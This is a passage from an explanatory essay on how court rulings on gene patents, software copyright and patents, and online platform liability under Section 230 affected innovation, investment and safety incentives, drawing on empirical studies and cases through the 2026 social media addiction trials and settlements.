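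*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) reports that 13 per cent of patented genes featured in a diagnostic test, against 6 per cent of other genes, but that scientists were already publishing more about the patented genes before anyone patented them. To separate the effect of patents from this earlier interest, the study took 15,530 genes that appeared in patent applications and compared the 4,858 for which the Patent Office granted a patent with the 10,672 for which it did not. The two groups were similar before the patent decisions and remained similar afterwards. The results rule out a change of more than 2 per cent in publications or clinical trials. The estimate for diagnostic tests is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 17 per cent.

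As a further check, Sampat and Williams used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Some supervisors assign applications by the last digit of the application number, so whether a gene gets a lenient examiner is largely luck. An examiner whose usual approval rate was ten percentage points higher raised the chance of a patent by 8.6 points. Genes patented through this luck saw no clear change in later research either, though the margins of error were wider. Sampat and Williams add that a study of patents invalidated in court found no effect in the field that includes most gene patents.

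The most likely explanation for the difference is access. Celera controlled its data, so researchers had to accept its terms before starting work. One scientist was unsure whether she could even share the data with her own graduate students. A company with an idea for a test had to reveal it to Celera, which could have developed a rival product. The sequences of patented genes, by contrast, were in public databases. Only about 5 per cent of academic laboratory scientists in one survey regularly checked for patents, and patent owners seldom sued. Sampat and Williams cannot exclude two other explanations, that gene patents were narrower than people believed or that companies also ignored them.

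Myriad's patents could still have done harm, because the study's result is an average over thousands of genes, and few patent owners enforced their rights as Myriad did. The study also recorded only whether a gene was used in any diagnostic test, so BRCA1 counted as a success even while one company controlled the testing and its price.

Removing patents can also push companies towards secrecy. Celera relied on contracts after most of its patent applications failed. After *Mayo*, the law firm Goodwin Procter advised clients to reconsider trade secrets for protecting diagnostic tests. Myriad had already stopped sharing its data on which BRCA variants cause disease, and losing its patents did not oblige it to publish the data.

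### What investors say and what they did

*Patent Eligibility and Investment* (Taylor, 2022) reports a survey of venture capital and private equity investors, about 74 per cent of whom agreed that patent eligibility was important in deciding whether to invest. Eighty-one per cent said they would invest less in pharmaceuticals if patents became harder to get, and 79 per cent said the same of biotechnology, compared with 39 per cent for software and the internet. But US patents ranked fourth among the factors in their decisions, after the quality of the people, the quality of the technology and the size of the market.

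The evidence about the rulings themselves is weaker. Only 474 of the 14,641 investors that Taylor approached took part, and 38 per cent of those knew at least one of the Supreme Court's eligibility cases. A third said that the cases had affected their firm's decisions, and about half of that third had reduced investment overall, which is roughly 30 people if only the knowledgeable investors answered these questions. Investors hurt by a ruling are also more likely to have heard of it and to answer a survey about it. But the survey could instead understate the harm, because it missed firms that had already left the field.

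McCarty (2021), in *Analysis finds VC investment in diagnostics took $9.3B hit in four years*, reports an estimate that venture investment in diagnostics would have been $9.3 billion higher over four years without *Mayo*. Schultz (2025), in *Declining Patent Reliability and Venture Capital Reallocation*, finds that patent-intensive industries' share of American venture capital fell from over 50 per cent in 2004 to 28 per cent in 2017. That decline began eight years before *Mayo*, and a boom in software investment would reduce the share even if investment in biotechnology did not fall.

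Diagnostics companies had other troubles in those years. Insurers changed how they paid for genetic tests, and the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly considered regulating them directly. The collapse of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that had deceived its investors, discouraged others from investing in the field. Cook-Deegan and colleagues accept that start-ups probably found it harder to raise venture capital after the rulings, but find no shortage of new tests. The number of tests on the American market rose from about 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000, mostly from established companies and from hospital and university laboratories, which did not need venture capital.

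## Software: copyright in programs and the limits of software patents

Software companies can use both copyright and patents to stop rivals. Copyright covers the way a programmer has written a program, needs no examination and lasts for decades. A patent can cover what a program does, so it can stop a rival who writes entirely new code. But an examiner has to approve the patent, and it expires after about 20 years.

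### Apple v. Franklin and the end of straight cloning

In 1982 Franklin Computer had about 75 employees and had sold fewer than 1,000 of its ACE 100 computers, while Apple had sold more than 400,000 Apple IIs. Franklin wanted its machine to run Apple II software, so it copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs, which manage a computer's internal work and help other programs run. James Huston, an Apple programmer, had hidden his name in one of them, and the name also appeared on Franklin's disk.

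Franklin admitted the copying but argued that copyright did not cover operating systems. The trial judge also had doubts, including whether copyright could cover a program stored on a chip as ones and zeros, which people cannot easily read, and he refused to order Franklin to stop. The Supreme Court had ruled against the music publisher in the piano-roll case of 1908 for much the same reason. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983), the Third Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision. Judge Dolores Sloviter pointed out that Congress had meant in 1976 to abolish the distinction between copies that people can read and copies that only machines can.

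Franklin also argued that an operating system was a method of operating a machine, and the Copyright Act excludes methods. Sloviter replied that Apple claimed only its instructions, not the method. If other people could write different programs that did the same job, Apple's program was one expression of an idea and copyright protected it. Franklin objected that there were few ways to write a system that would run all existing Apple II software. Sloviter answered that total compatibility was "a commercial and competitive objective" with no bearing on the question.

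After the Third Circuit's ruling, a rival could still build a machine that ran another company's software, but it had to write its own operating system instead of copying the original, which would have been cheaper. Compaq, whose machine went on sale before the ruling, had shown how to do this with IBM's personal computer. One group of engineers described what IBM's built-in software did, and a second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a replacement.

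### Lotus v. Borland and the menu commands

Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s. It had 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", arranged in more than 50 menus. Users could record a series of commands as a "macro" and replay it with one keystroke. Borland spent nearly three years developing a rival, Quattro, and wrote its own code. But it included a copy of the whole Lotus menu structure as an option, so Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros.

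Lotus sued Borland in 1990. The trial judge ruled in 1992 that Borland had infringed Lotus's copyright, because Lotus could have chosen among millions of possible menus and could have named the "Copy" command "Clone" or "Ditto". Borland removed the menus immediately but kept a feature that ran Lotus macros, and in 1993 the judge banned that feature too. Lotus's $300 million damages claim threatened to put Borland out of business, according to Brown's *Copyright Ruling Against Borland Overturned*.

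The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed the judgment in *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International Inc.* (1995). Judge Norman Stahl held that Lotus's menus were a "method of operation", which copyright cannot protect however creative the choices behind them. He compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder. He also thought it absurd to make people learn a different way to print in every program they used.

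Sloviter had found Apple's code protectable because alternatives existed, but Stahl found alternatives irrelevant to the menus. A rival can write different code that performs the same functions, but changing the commands would force users to work differently.

Judge Michael Boudin agreed with the result but was more concerned that customers who had put their own effort into learning the Lotus commands would be captives of Lotus even if a better spreadsheet appeared. He suggested that a court could instead excuse Borland's copying because Borland had built a better product. That approach would not automatically protect a company that copied the menus and added nothing.

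Rivals could now copy a program's commands and run its users' macros, at least in New England. They still could not copy its code, and Stahl's reasoning did not extend to screen displays or on-screen explanations. In 1996 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent. The victory came too late to do much for Borland's spreadsheet, which Borland had sold to Novell in 1994. Microsoft Excel was displacing Lotus 1-2-3 anyway.

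### Google v. Oracle and the programmers' shortcuts

In 2005 Google bought Android, a start-up working on smartphone software. About six million programmers knew Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems had invented, and Google wanted them to write apps for Android. It tried to license Sun's Java platform, but the talks failed, apparently because Sun insisted that programs be able to run on any machine. Google then wrote millions of lines of its own code and copied about 11,500 lines from Sun.

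The lines Google copied belonged to an application programming interface (API), a library of ready-made tasks that programmers can call up with short commands. To find the larger of 4 and 6, for example, a Java programmer types java.lang.Math.max(4, 6). The "declaring code" links this command to the right task in the library, and the "implementing code" makes the comparison. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied the declaring code so that programmers could use the commands they already knew.

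Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google. The Federal Circuit held that copyright covered the lines, and later overturned a jury's finding that Google's copying was fair use. In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer assumed, without deciding, that the lines were copyrightable, and found that all four fair use factors favoured Google:

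- **Nature of the work.** Much of the value of declaring code comes from the time that programmers spend learning it, so it is further from the core of copyright than most code.
- **Purpose.** Google used the lines to build a new platform for smartphones, which made the use transformative.
- **Amount.** The lines were only 0.4 per cent of the API's 2.86 million.
- **Market.** The jury could have found that Sun would have failed in smartphones anyway. Enforcing the copyright would also turn the code into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs", and only Oracle would have the key.

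Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Samuel Alito. He wrote that Google's copying had erased 97.5 per cent of the value of Oracle's partnership with Amazon, and that Apple and Microsoft had managed to write their own declaring code. Because Congress had protected instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly", he saw no basis for giving declaring code less protection than other code, and he found it hard to imagine when it would still be protected. The law professor Adam Mossoff notes that Breyer, as an academic in 1970, had argued that computer programs should not yet receive copyright.

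A developer can now copy an interface, write new code behind it and use it to bring programmers to a new kind of device. It is less clear whether a direct competitor could do this, because Breyer relied on the difference between phones and desktop computers and said that earlier rulings on "knockoff" products still stood. The Court also left open whether copyright covers interfaces at all, so a small company that copies one may have to prove fair use, which took Google more than ten years and a great deal of money. Reusing interfaces was already common, so the ruling mostly preserved existing practice. Fair use is also the main defence for training AI on copyrighted work.

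### State Street and Alice

A company that wrote all its own code could still infringe a patent on what the code did. Sloviter had called the patenting of software methods "an issue as yet unresolved" in 1983. The Federal Circuit largely resolved it in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998). Signature had patented a computer system for managing mutual funds that pooled their investments. The court held that the system was eligible for a patent because the share price it calculated was a "useful, concrete and tangible result", and that the law had no special exception for business methods.

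The Patent Office received about 1,300 applications in its main category for business software in fiscal 1998 and more than 7,000 in fiscal 2000. The internet boom of those years would have brought many of these applications anyway. The patents affected what rivals could build. In 1999 Amazon patented one-click ordering and obtained an injunction against the bookseller Barnes & Noble, which added a step to its checkout. An appeals court lifted the injunction in 2001 because of doubts about the patent's validity.

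The Supreme Court reversed most of this expansion in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014). Alice owned patents on a computerised method of using a third party to make sure that both sides of a financial trade would pay. All nine justices ruled against it. They applied the test from *Mayo*, the drug-dosing case, and held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

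Patent examiners responded quickly to the ruling. *Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a report from the Patent Office's economists, examines 33 areas of technology that the ruling affected. In the 18 months after it, an examiner's first response to an application became 31 per cent more likely to include a rejection on the ground that the subject could not be patented. The rejection rate also varied 26 per cent more from one examiner to the next, so an applicant's chances depended more on which examiner handled the application.

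In January 2019 the Patent Office told examiners to apply the test more narrowly. Within a year, these rejections had become 25 per cent less likely and the variation had fallen by 44 per cent. If the 25 per cent fall was measured from the peak, it brought rejections back almost to their old level (1.31 × 0.75 = 0.98). But courts do not have to follow this guidance, so a patent granted under it can still be ruled invalid in a lawsuit.

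In the first two years after *Alice*, courts struck down most of the patents that defendants challenged under the ruling. Plaintiffs filed about 6,000 patent suits in 2013 and about 4,500 in 2016. *Alice* probably caused some of this decline, because defendants could often use it to end a case before expensive discovery. But since 2012 they had also been able to challenge patents more cheaply at the Patent Office. The totals cover every kind of patent, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

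### Fifty per cent more citations

It is hard to tell whether software patents hold back other inventors. In their 2015 article *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions on the validity of 1,258 patents between 1983 and 2008. They measured later research by counting how often other owners' new patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. Inventors must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has struck them down, so the count can continue after a patent is invalidated.

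The patents that the court struck down received about as many later citations as those it upheld, but this comparison hides any increase in research that comes from striking patents down. When a technology becomes more promising, more inventors build on it and its owner spends more on lawyers to defend the patent, so the surviving patents tend to be in busier fields.

Random assignment of judges removes this bias. A computer program assigns three Federal Circuit judges to each case, and judges differ greatly in how often they vote to invalidate patents. One did so in 24 per cent of cases and another in 76 per cent. If three judges vote independently and each votes to invalidate 30 per cent of the time, their panel will invalidate in about 22 per cent of cases. If each does so half the time, the panel will invalidate in 50 per cent. Galasso and Schankerman calculated each panel's chance of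 invalidating a patent, using only the judges' votes in other cases. As expected under random assignment, panels with a higher chance did not receive older, broader or more heavily cited patents than other panels.

Suppose that lenient panels strike down 20 of every 100 patents and tough panels strike down 50, and that patents that went before tough panels later received 15 per cent more citations on average. The only systematic difference between the groups is the extra 30 invalidations, so each of them must have raised citations by about 50 per cent (15 ÷ 0.30).

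The study found that losing a patent raised later citations to it by about 50 per cent. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new inventors who needed time to enter the field, not from publicity about the court case. Patents more than 15 years old, which were about to expire anyway, showed no effect.

The average hides large differences between fields:

| Field | Estimated rise in citations after invalidation |
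|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | 320% |
| Electronics | 203% |
| Computers and communications | 178% |
| Drugs, chemicals, mechanical | No significant effect |

The effect came from patents whose owners held more than 102 patents, and from follower firms that held only a few. When a large owner lost a patent, citations to it from small firms rose by about 520 per cent. No other combination of owner and follower size showed a significant change.

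The likely explanation is that large owners and small followers often fail to agree on a licence. Suppose a start-up's improvement would earn either $10 million or $2 million after costs. The start-up knows which, but the patent owner thinks both are equally likely. The owner would earn a certain $2 million by asking for $2 million, but an average of $5 million by asking for $10 million, so it asks for $10 million and half of all such projects never happen. Negotiations are harder in fields such as computing, where one product may need licences from many owners. Large companies can trade patents with each other, but a small firm has few to offer.

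The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the margin of error around the 50 per cent estimate runs from about 3 to about 120 per cent. The figures in the table come from a model that uses only the complexity of a field and the concentration of its patents. When Galasso and Schankerman estimated each field separately, the effects for computers and medical instruments were several times larger and the effect for electronics disappeared. The best support comes from a different measure. Companies asked regulators to approve more related medical devices after a court struck down a device patent, whereas the number of related drug trials did not change significantly after a drug patent was struck down.

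A tiny fraction of patents reaches the Federal Circuit, and those are unusually valuable, so the average patent probably blocks less research than they do. The study also covers individual patents that courts invalidated while the patent system stayed in place. *Alice* removed protection from a whole category of inventions, which also reduces the reward for the next inventor.

### The case that start-ups need patents

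Some economists and patent officials argue that weaker patents hurt young software companies, because investors treat a patent as a sign of quality and as protection from larger rivals. Galasso and Schankerman, citing research, accept that patents help small firms attract venture capital. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020), by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, uses the luck of getting a lenient examiner to compare start-ups that won their first patent with similar ones that did not. Five years later, the winners' employment had grown 55 per cent more and their sales 80 per cent more, partly because they found it easier to raise money. The US Patent and Trademark Office warns that the uncertainty after *Alice* may have reduced investment and made it harder for start-ups to get funding.

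This is good evidence that a patent helps the start-up that owns it, but it does not show that *Alice* hurt software start-ups as a group. The start-up study covers all industries, and some of the growth of start-ups that won patents may have come at the expense of competitors without them. Taylor's survey also suggests that patents matter much less to investment in software than in drugs or biotechnology.

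Both sides may be right, because a start-up gains from its own patents and loses from those of the large companies it has to negotiate with. *Alice* weakened both, so it probably hurt start-ups whose main asset was a patented business method and helped those that mainly feared lawsuits from bigger companies.

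## Websites and their users: from Stratton Oakmont to social media trials

Customers wrote most of the material on the online services of the early 1990s, and some of it was false. US courts had two models for deciding when an intermediary, a company that carries or hosts what other people say or share, is responsible for a libel. A newspaper is responsible for any libel it prints, even in a reader's letter, while a bookshop is responsible for a libellous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it.

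### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold subscribers access to more than 150 forums. One carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter of gossip about broadcast journalists. In 1990 a company called Cubby started a rival newsletter, and later sued CompuServe because Rumorville had allegedly called the rival a scam. Rumorville's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop. Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the statements, so CompuServe won without a trial.

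Prodigy, a competitor with about two million subscribers, advertised itself as a service for families. It published content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a stockbroking firm, of criminal fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy replied that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many for staff to read.

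In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed with the *Cubby* ruling but thought Prodigy's case was different because the company had chosen to control what appeared on its boards.

Suppose the users of a service post 1,000 libels a year, and each does $50,000 of harm. Moderators would cost $1 million a year and catch 900 of them, which would cut the harm from $50 million to $5 million. Under the two New York rulings, the service would usually owe nothing without moderators, because courts would treat it like a bookshop. If it hired them, courts would treat it like a newspaper, and it would owe $5 million for the 100 libels they missed.

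| Rule | Liability without moderators | Liability with moderators | Safety incentive to hire them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* together | $0 | $5 million | −$6 million |
| Every service is a publisher | $50 million | $5 million | +$44 million |
| No service is a publisher | $0 | $0 | −$1 million |

Either of the simpler rules gives the company a better reason to moderate than the two rulings combined. On this view, Ain's mistake was to make liability depend on whether the company moderated. File-sharing companies later responded to a similar problem by designing software they could not monitor.

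Ain's ruling did not bind any other court, and the case never reached an appeal, because Stratton Oakmont dropped it in October 1995 after Prodigy apologised. New York's highest court might have corrected the rule even if Congress had not acted first. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), it held under ordinary libel law that Prodigy did not become the publisher of every message just because it reserved the power to remove some of them.

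### Section 230 and the man with the T-shirts

Two members of the House of Representatives, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted a response to the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling within weeks. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, and it became law in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act. In its report on the final bill, the committee named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision that Congress meant to overrule.

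Section 230 has two main protections. The first bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable. The law does not protect services from federal criminal charges or copyright claims, which is why copyright owners could sue Napster. It also does not cover material that the service helped to create.

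Section 230's wording left room to argue that an online service was still liable once it knew about a libel, as a bookshop is even though it is not a publisher. Kenneth Zeran made that argument. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to ring "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it. He told AOL, which removed the advertisement, but new ones appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he could not change the number because he ran his business from it.

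In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had complained. He also reasoned that if complaints created liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly or delete the message, so anyone who disliked a message could get rid of it by complaining. Like the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, liability based on knowledge would also discourage services from looking for bad material, because what they found could make them liable.

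Other federal appeals courts followed the Zeran ruling. Critics, including Justice Clarence Thomas in a 2020 opinion, think the judge read too much into the statute. The incentive argument is also weaker when a company learns of a message from a complaint than when it finds the message itself. AOL did not choose to hear from Zeran, and making it liable for ignoring his calls would not have discouraged it from hiring moderators. The stronger objection to liability based on complaints is that companies would remove lawful messages. Prodigy, for example, would probably have deleted the user's accusation of fraud against Stratton Oakmont, which was true. The firm's founder and its president both pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.

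### Whether Section 230 built the industry

The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American internet companies succeeded partly because US law in the 1990s spared them liability that their European and Asian rivals faced. Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer and historian of Section 230, made a stronger claim in the title of his 2019 book, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. Both point out that social networks, review sites and Wikipedia depend on user material that nobody could check in advance.

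The comparison with Europe is the main evidence. Since 2000, EU law has protected hosting companies from liability for illegal material only if they do not know about it or remove it quickly once they do. Member states may not force hosts to monitor everything. The European approach is close to the rule that Zeran wanted, and Europe produced no social network to match Facebook.

But American companies had other advantages, including a large market in one language and far more venture capital. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 became law. Facebook and YouTube also went on to dominate Europe while obeying its notice rule, so the rule cannot have made their business impossible. In the United States, both companies have always had to remove infringing files when copyright owners notify them, and YouTube grew enormous under that system. Neither Chander nor Kosseff measured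 Section 230's effect on investment the way Lerner and Rafert did for the Cablevision ruling.

Section 230 probably had its largest effect on reviews, comments and other criticism of people who might sue, and a smaller one on whether the United States had an internet industry at all. A restaurant that receives a bad review has an incentive to call it libel, and a small review site cannot find out who is right. Without Section 230, the site would delete the review or pay lawyers. Evidence from copyright shows how often a notice rule would go wrong. In a 2016 study of more than 100 million takedown requests, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity.

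The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 addressed the *Stratton Oakmont* problem by providing that a host does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. The act kept the notice rule, which Wilkinson had rejected in the United States.

### A reason to moderate, but no penalty for refusing

The last row of the table above shows the outcome under Section 230. The law removes the $5 million penalty for hiring moderators, but a company that hires them is still $1 million worse off than one that does nothing. It may hire them anyway to please users and advertisers, but it has no such reason if it profits from the abuse.

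Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), objected that the courts were protecting websites that encouraged harassment or the posting of private sexual images. They proposed that a service keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. Courts would then ask whether a service was careful, as in an ordinary negligence case, instead of whether it was a publisher.

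Matthew Herrick's case shows the problem they had in mind. A former boyfriend used the dating app Grindr to impersonate Herrick, and about 1,100 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick and others reported the profiles to Grindr about 100 times. He sued over the app's design, arguing that it lacked basic tools for detecting and blocking abusive accounts. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred these claims, because the harm came from what another user had posted.

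The objection to Citron and Wittes is that the parties would have to argue in every case over whether a service took reasonable care. Eric Goldman has defended Section 230 mainly because it lets a judge end a suit before discovery, which a small company may not be able to afford. Congress has narrowed the law once, in 2018, when it removed protection for services that knowingly help sex trafficking, and the result supports that worry. Within days, Craigslist closed its whole personal ads section, including the lawful ads. Closing the free section cost less than finding out what its users were doing. In the next three years, federal prosecutors brought only one case under the new offence.

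### Suing the designer

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 113 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat with a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo. Many users wrongly believed that the app rewarded speeds over 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the victims sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. Section 230 bars a claim only if it treats the service as the publisher of someone else's information. The court held that the parents were treating Snap as a manufacturer, which has a duty to make its product reasonably safe. Snap could meet that duty by changing its own filter, without reading or removing anything a user had sent. A simple way to apply the test is to ask what the company would have had to do to avoid the injury. If it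 could only have blocked users' posts, Section 230 applies.

Families of people killed by the Islamic State in Paris and Istanbul sued Google, Twitter and Facebook, arguing that the companies helped the group by hosting and recommending its videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices held that this was not aiding terrorism, even if the companies knew the group used their services, because their algorithms treated its videos like any others. The similar claim in *Gonzalez v. Google* would probably fail for the same reason, so the Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

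The Third Circuit decided the question the next year in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying to copy a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge in her feed. Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided, and the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit disagreed, in a suit over racist material that Facebook had recommended to the man who murdered nine people in a Charleston church.

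Applied broadly, the Third Circuit's reasoning brings back some of the trouble with *Stratton Oakmont*. A service that shows posts in chronological order, or only in response to a search, makes fewer choices of its own and is more likely to stay immune. A service that ranks posts, even to push dangerous videos down the list, becomes responsible for the posts it still shows. The reasoning is fairer when applied to TikTok's case, where the algorithm recommended a video to a ten-year-old who had not asked for it.

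### Which features a plaintiff could attack

Starting in 2022, thousands of families and school districts sued the owners of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, claiming that the apps' design made children use them compulsively. The courts grouped the suits into one set in California's state courts under Judge Carolyn Kuhl and another in federal court under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In late 2023 both judges allowed claims over design to continue, but they differed on which ones.

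Kuhl rejected the claim that the apps were defective products but allowed claims for negligence. She reasoned that features such as endless scrolling could harm a child whatever posts the child saw. Gonzalez Rogers assessed each feature separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a user's appearance, because the companies could fix these without hiding anyone's posts. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, algorithms that maximise use and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would mean showing users fewer of other people's posts.

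One weakness in Kuhl's view is that an endless feed would keep few children awake if its videos were dull, so the harm cannot be wholly separated from the posts. Gonzalez Rogers's view does not account well for decisions such as sending notifications at midnight, which have little to do with any particular post. No appellate court has resolved the disagreement in a case that went to a verdict.

### The verdicts of 2026

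The first trial began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child. Hers was the first claim of social media addiction to reach a US jury, according to AEI. It was also a bellwether, a test case that shows both sides how juries respond to their arguments. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial started. On 25 March the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had contributed to Kaley's depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the total, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports.

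The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed a few days later, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The sum is trivial for either company, so the appeals matter mainly for their legal effect. A published decision by a state appeals court would bind every trial court in California, where most large technology companies are based.

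No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. YouTube settled the next case in June, a decision The Next Web (2026) links to YouTube's loss in March. The plaintiff then dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection, according to Belcher. Another trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled on the 30th, and Snap's agreements with both plaintiffs ended the trial the following Monday, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Kuhl's court has more trials planned for 2027.

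The first school district case, from rural Breathitt County in Kentucky, also settled in May, with about 1,200 similar cases waiting (Fortune, 2026). The parties did not announce the terms, but Levine (2026), in *Kentucky Schools Win $27 Million Social Media Settlement*, puts the total at $27 million. The same payment to all 1,200 districts would come to about $32 billion. The real cost would surely be lower, since companies pay extra to avoid a first verdict, but the size of that figure explains why they did not want one.

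### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico's attorney general took a different route around Section 230. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, not as a publisher. In the first phase of the case, in March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. The maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation brought the total to $375 million. According to PPC Land, Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance.

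A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to everyone, such as clean air. In August Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. He found that the platforms had contributed significantly to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers and had helped people exploit children sexually. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, according to Tech Policy Press, and to add safety measures over the next five years. Zweifel-Keegan compares the public nuisance theory to the one used against makers of lead paint.

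A state's suit can change a company's safety incentive more than a single family's can. Most injured children never sue, and those who do must prove that an app, rather than something else in their lives, made them ill. A state can collect for all of them at once and needs to prove only that the platforms contributed to the overall problem.

In October, in another New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta to pay the state a much larger sum, $25 billion, after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The case was about what Meta had told people, and Section 230 has never protected a company's own false statements. Large penalties for misleading safety claims give companies a good reason to make their claims true, but also a reason to make fewer claims.

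### Why Meta settled with the states

Attorneys general from dozens of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and in June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let their main claims go to trial. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, puts Meta's potential liability at a trillion dollars. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The judge approved the main agreement quickly but pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

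Meta had earned a net profit of around $16 billion in the previous quarter, and an expert quoted in WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* called the payment "hardly a body blow". Spread over ten years, it is less than 3 per cent of annual profit at that rate. New Mexico went to trial instead, and its first two awards total $942 million, or about $440 per resident, compared with at most about $60 per resident for the 47 states that settled. An appeal could still reduce New Mexico's awards, a risk the other states avoided.

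The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The table compares these changes with Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 ruling on which features the private plaintiffs could sue over.

| Feature for users under 18 | Could plaintiffs sue over it? | What Meta agreed to in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default limit on daily use | No | Two hours, unless a parent lifts it |
| Block on use at night | No | Midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
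| Feed chosen by an algorithm | No | An option to turn personalisation off |
| Age checks | Yes | Stronger checks |
| Parental controls | Yes | More tools for parents |
| Appearance filters | Yes | A ban on filters that mimic cosmetic surgery |

So the states obtained by agreement several things that the same judge had held private plaintiffs could not sue for. Critics quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) argue that some of the terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. A company can give up rights to end a lawsuit, so the settlement does not show whether other companies could be forced to accept the same terms. The agreement also sets no standard of care outside the participating states, as JURIST points out, and leaves families and schools free to sue.

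A company that limits teenagers to two hours a day may lose them to an app that doesn't, so a precaution that the whole industry could afford can be too expensive for one firm. One clause of the settlement addresses this by lowering Meta's daily limit to one hour if its main rivals accept similar terms. Orlando Weekly reports that Meta will pay only 70 per cent of the money, about $12.7 billion, unless TikTok and YouTube agree to a one-hour limit. The states therefore stand to gain about $5 billion if they can persuade those two companies to agree, and Meta seems willing to pay that much to avoid being the only one with the limit.

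### Did the lawsuits change the apps?

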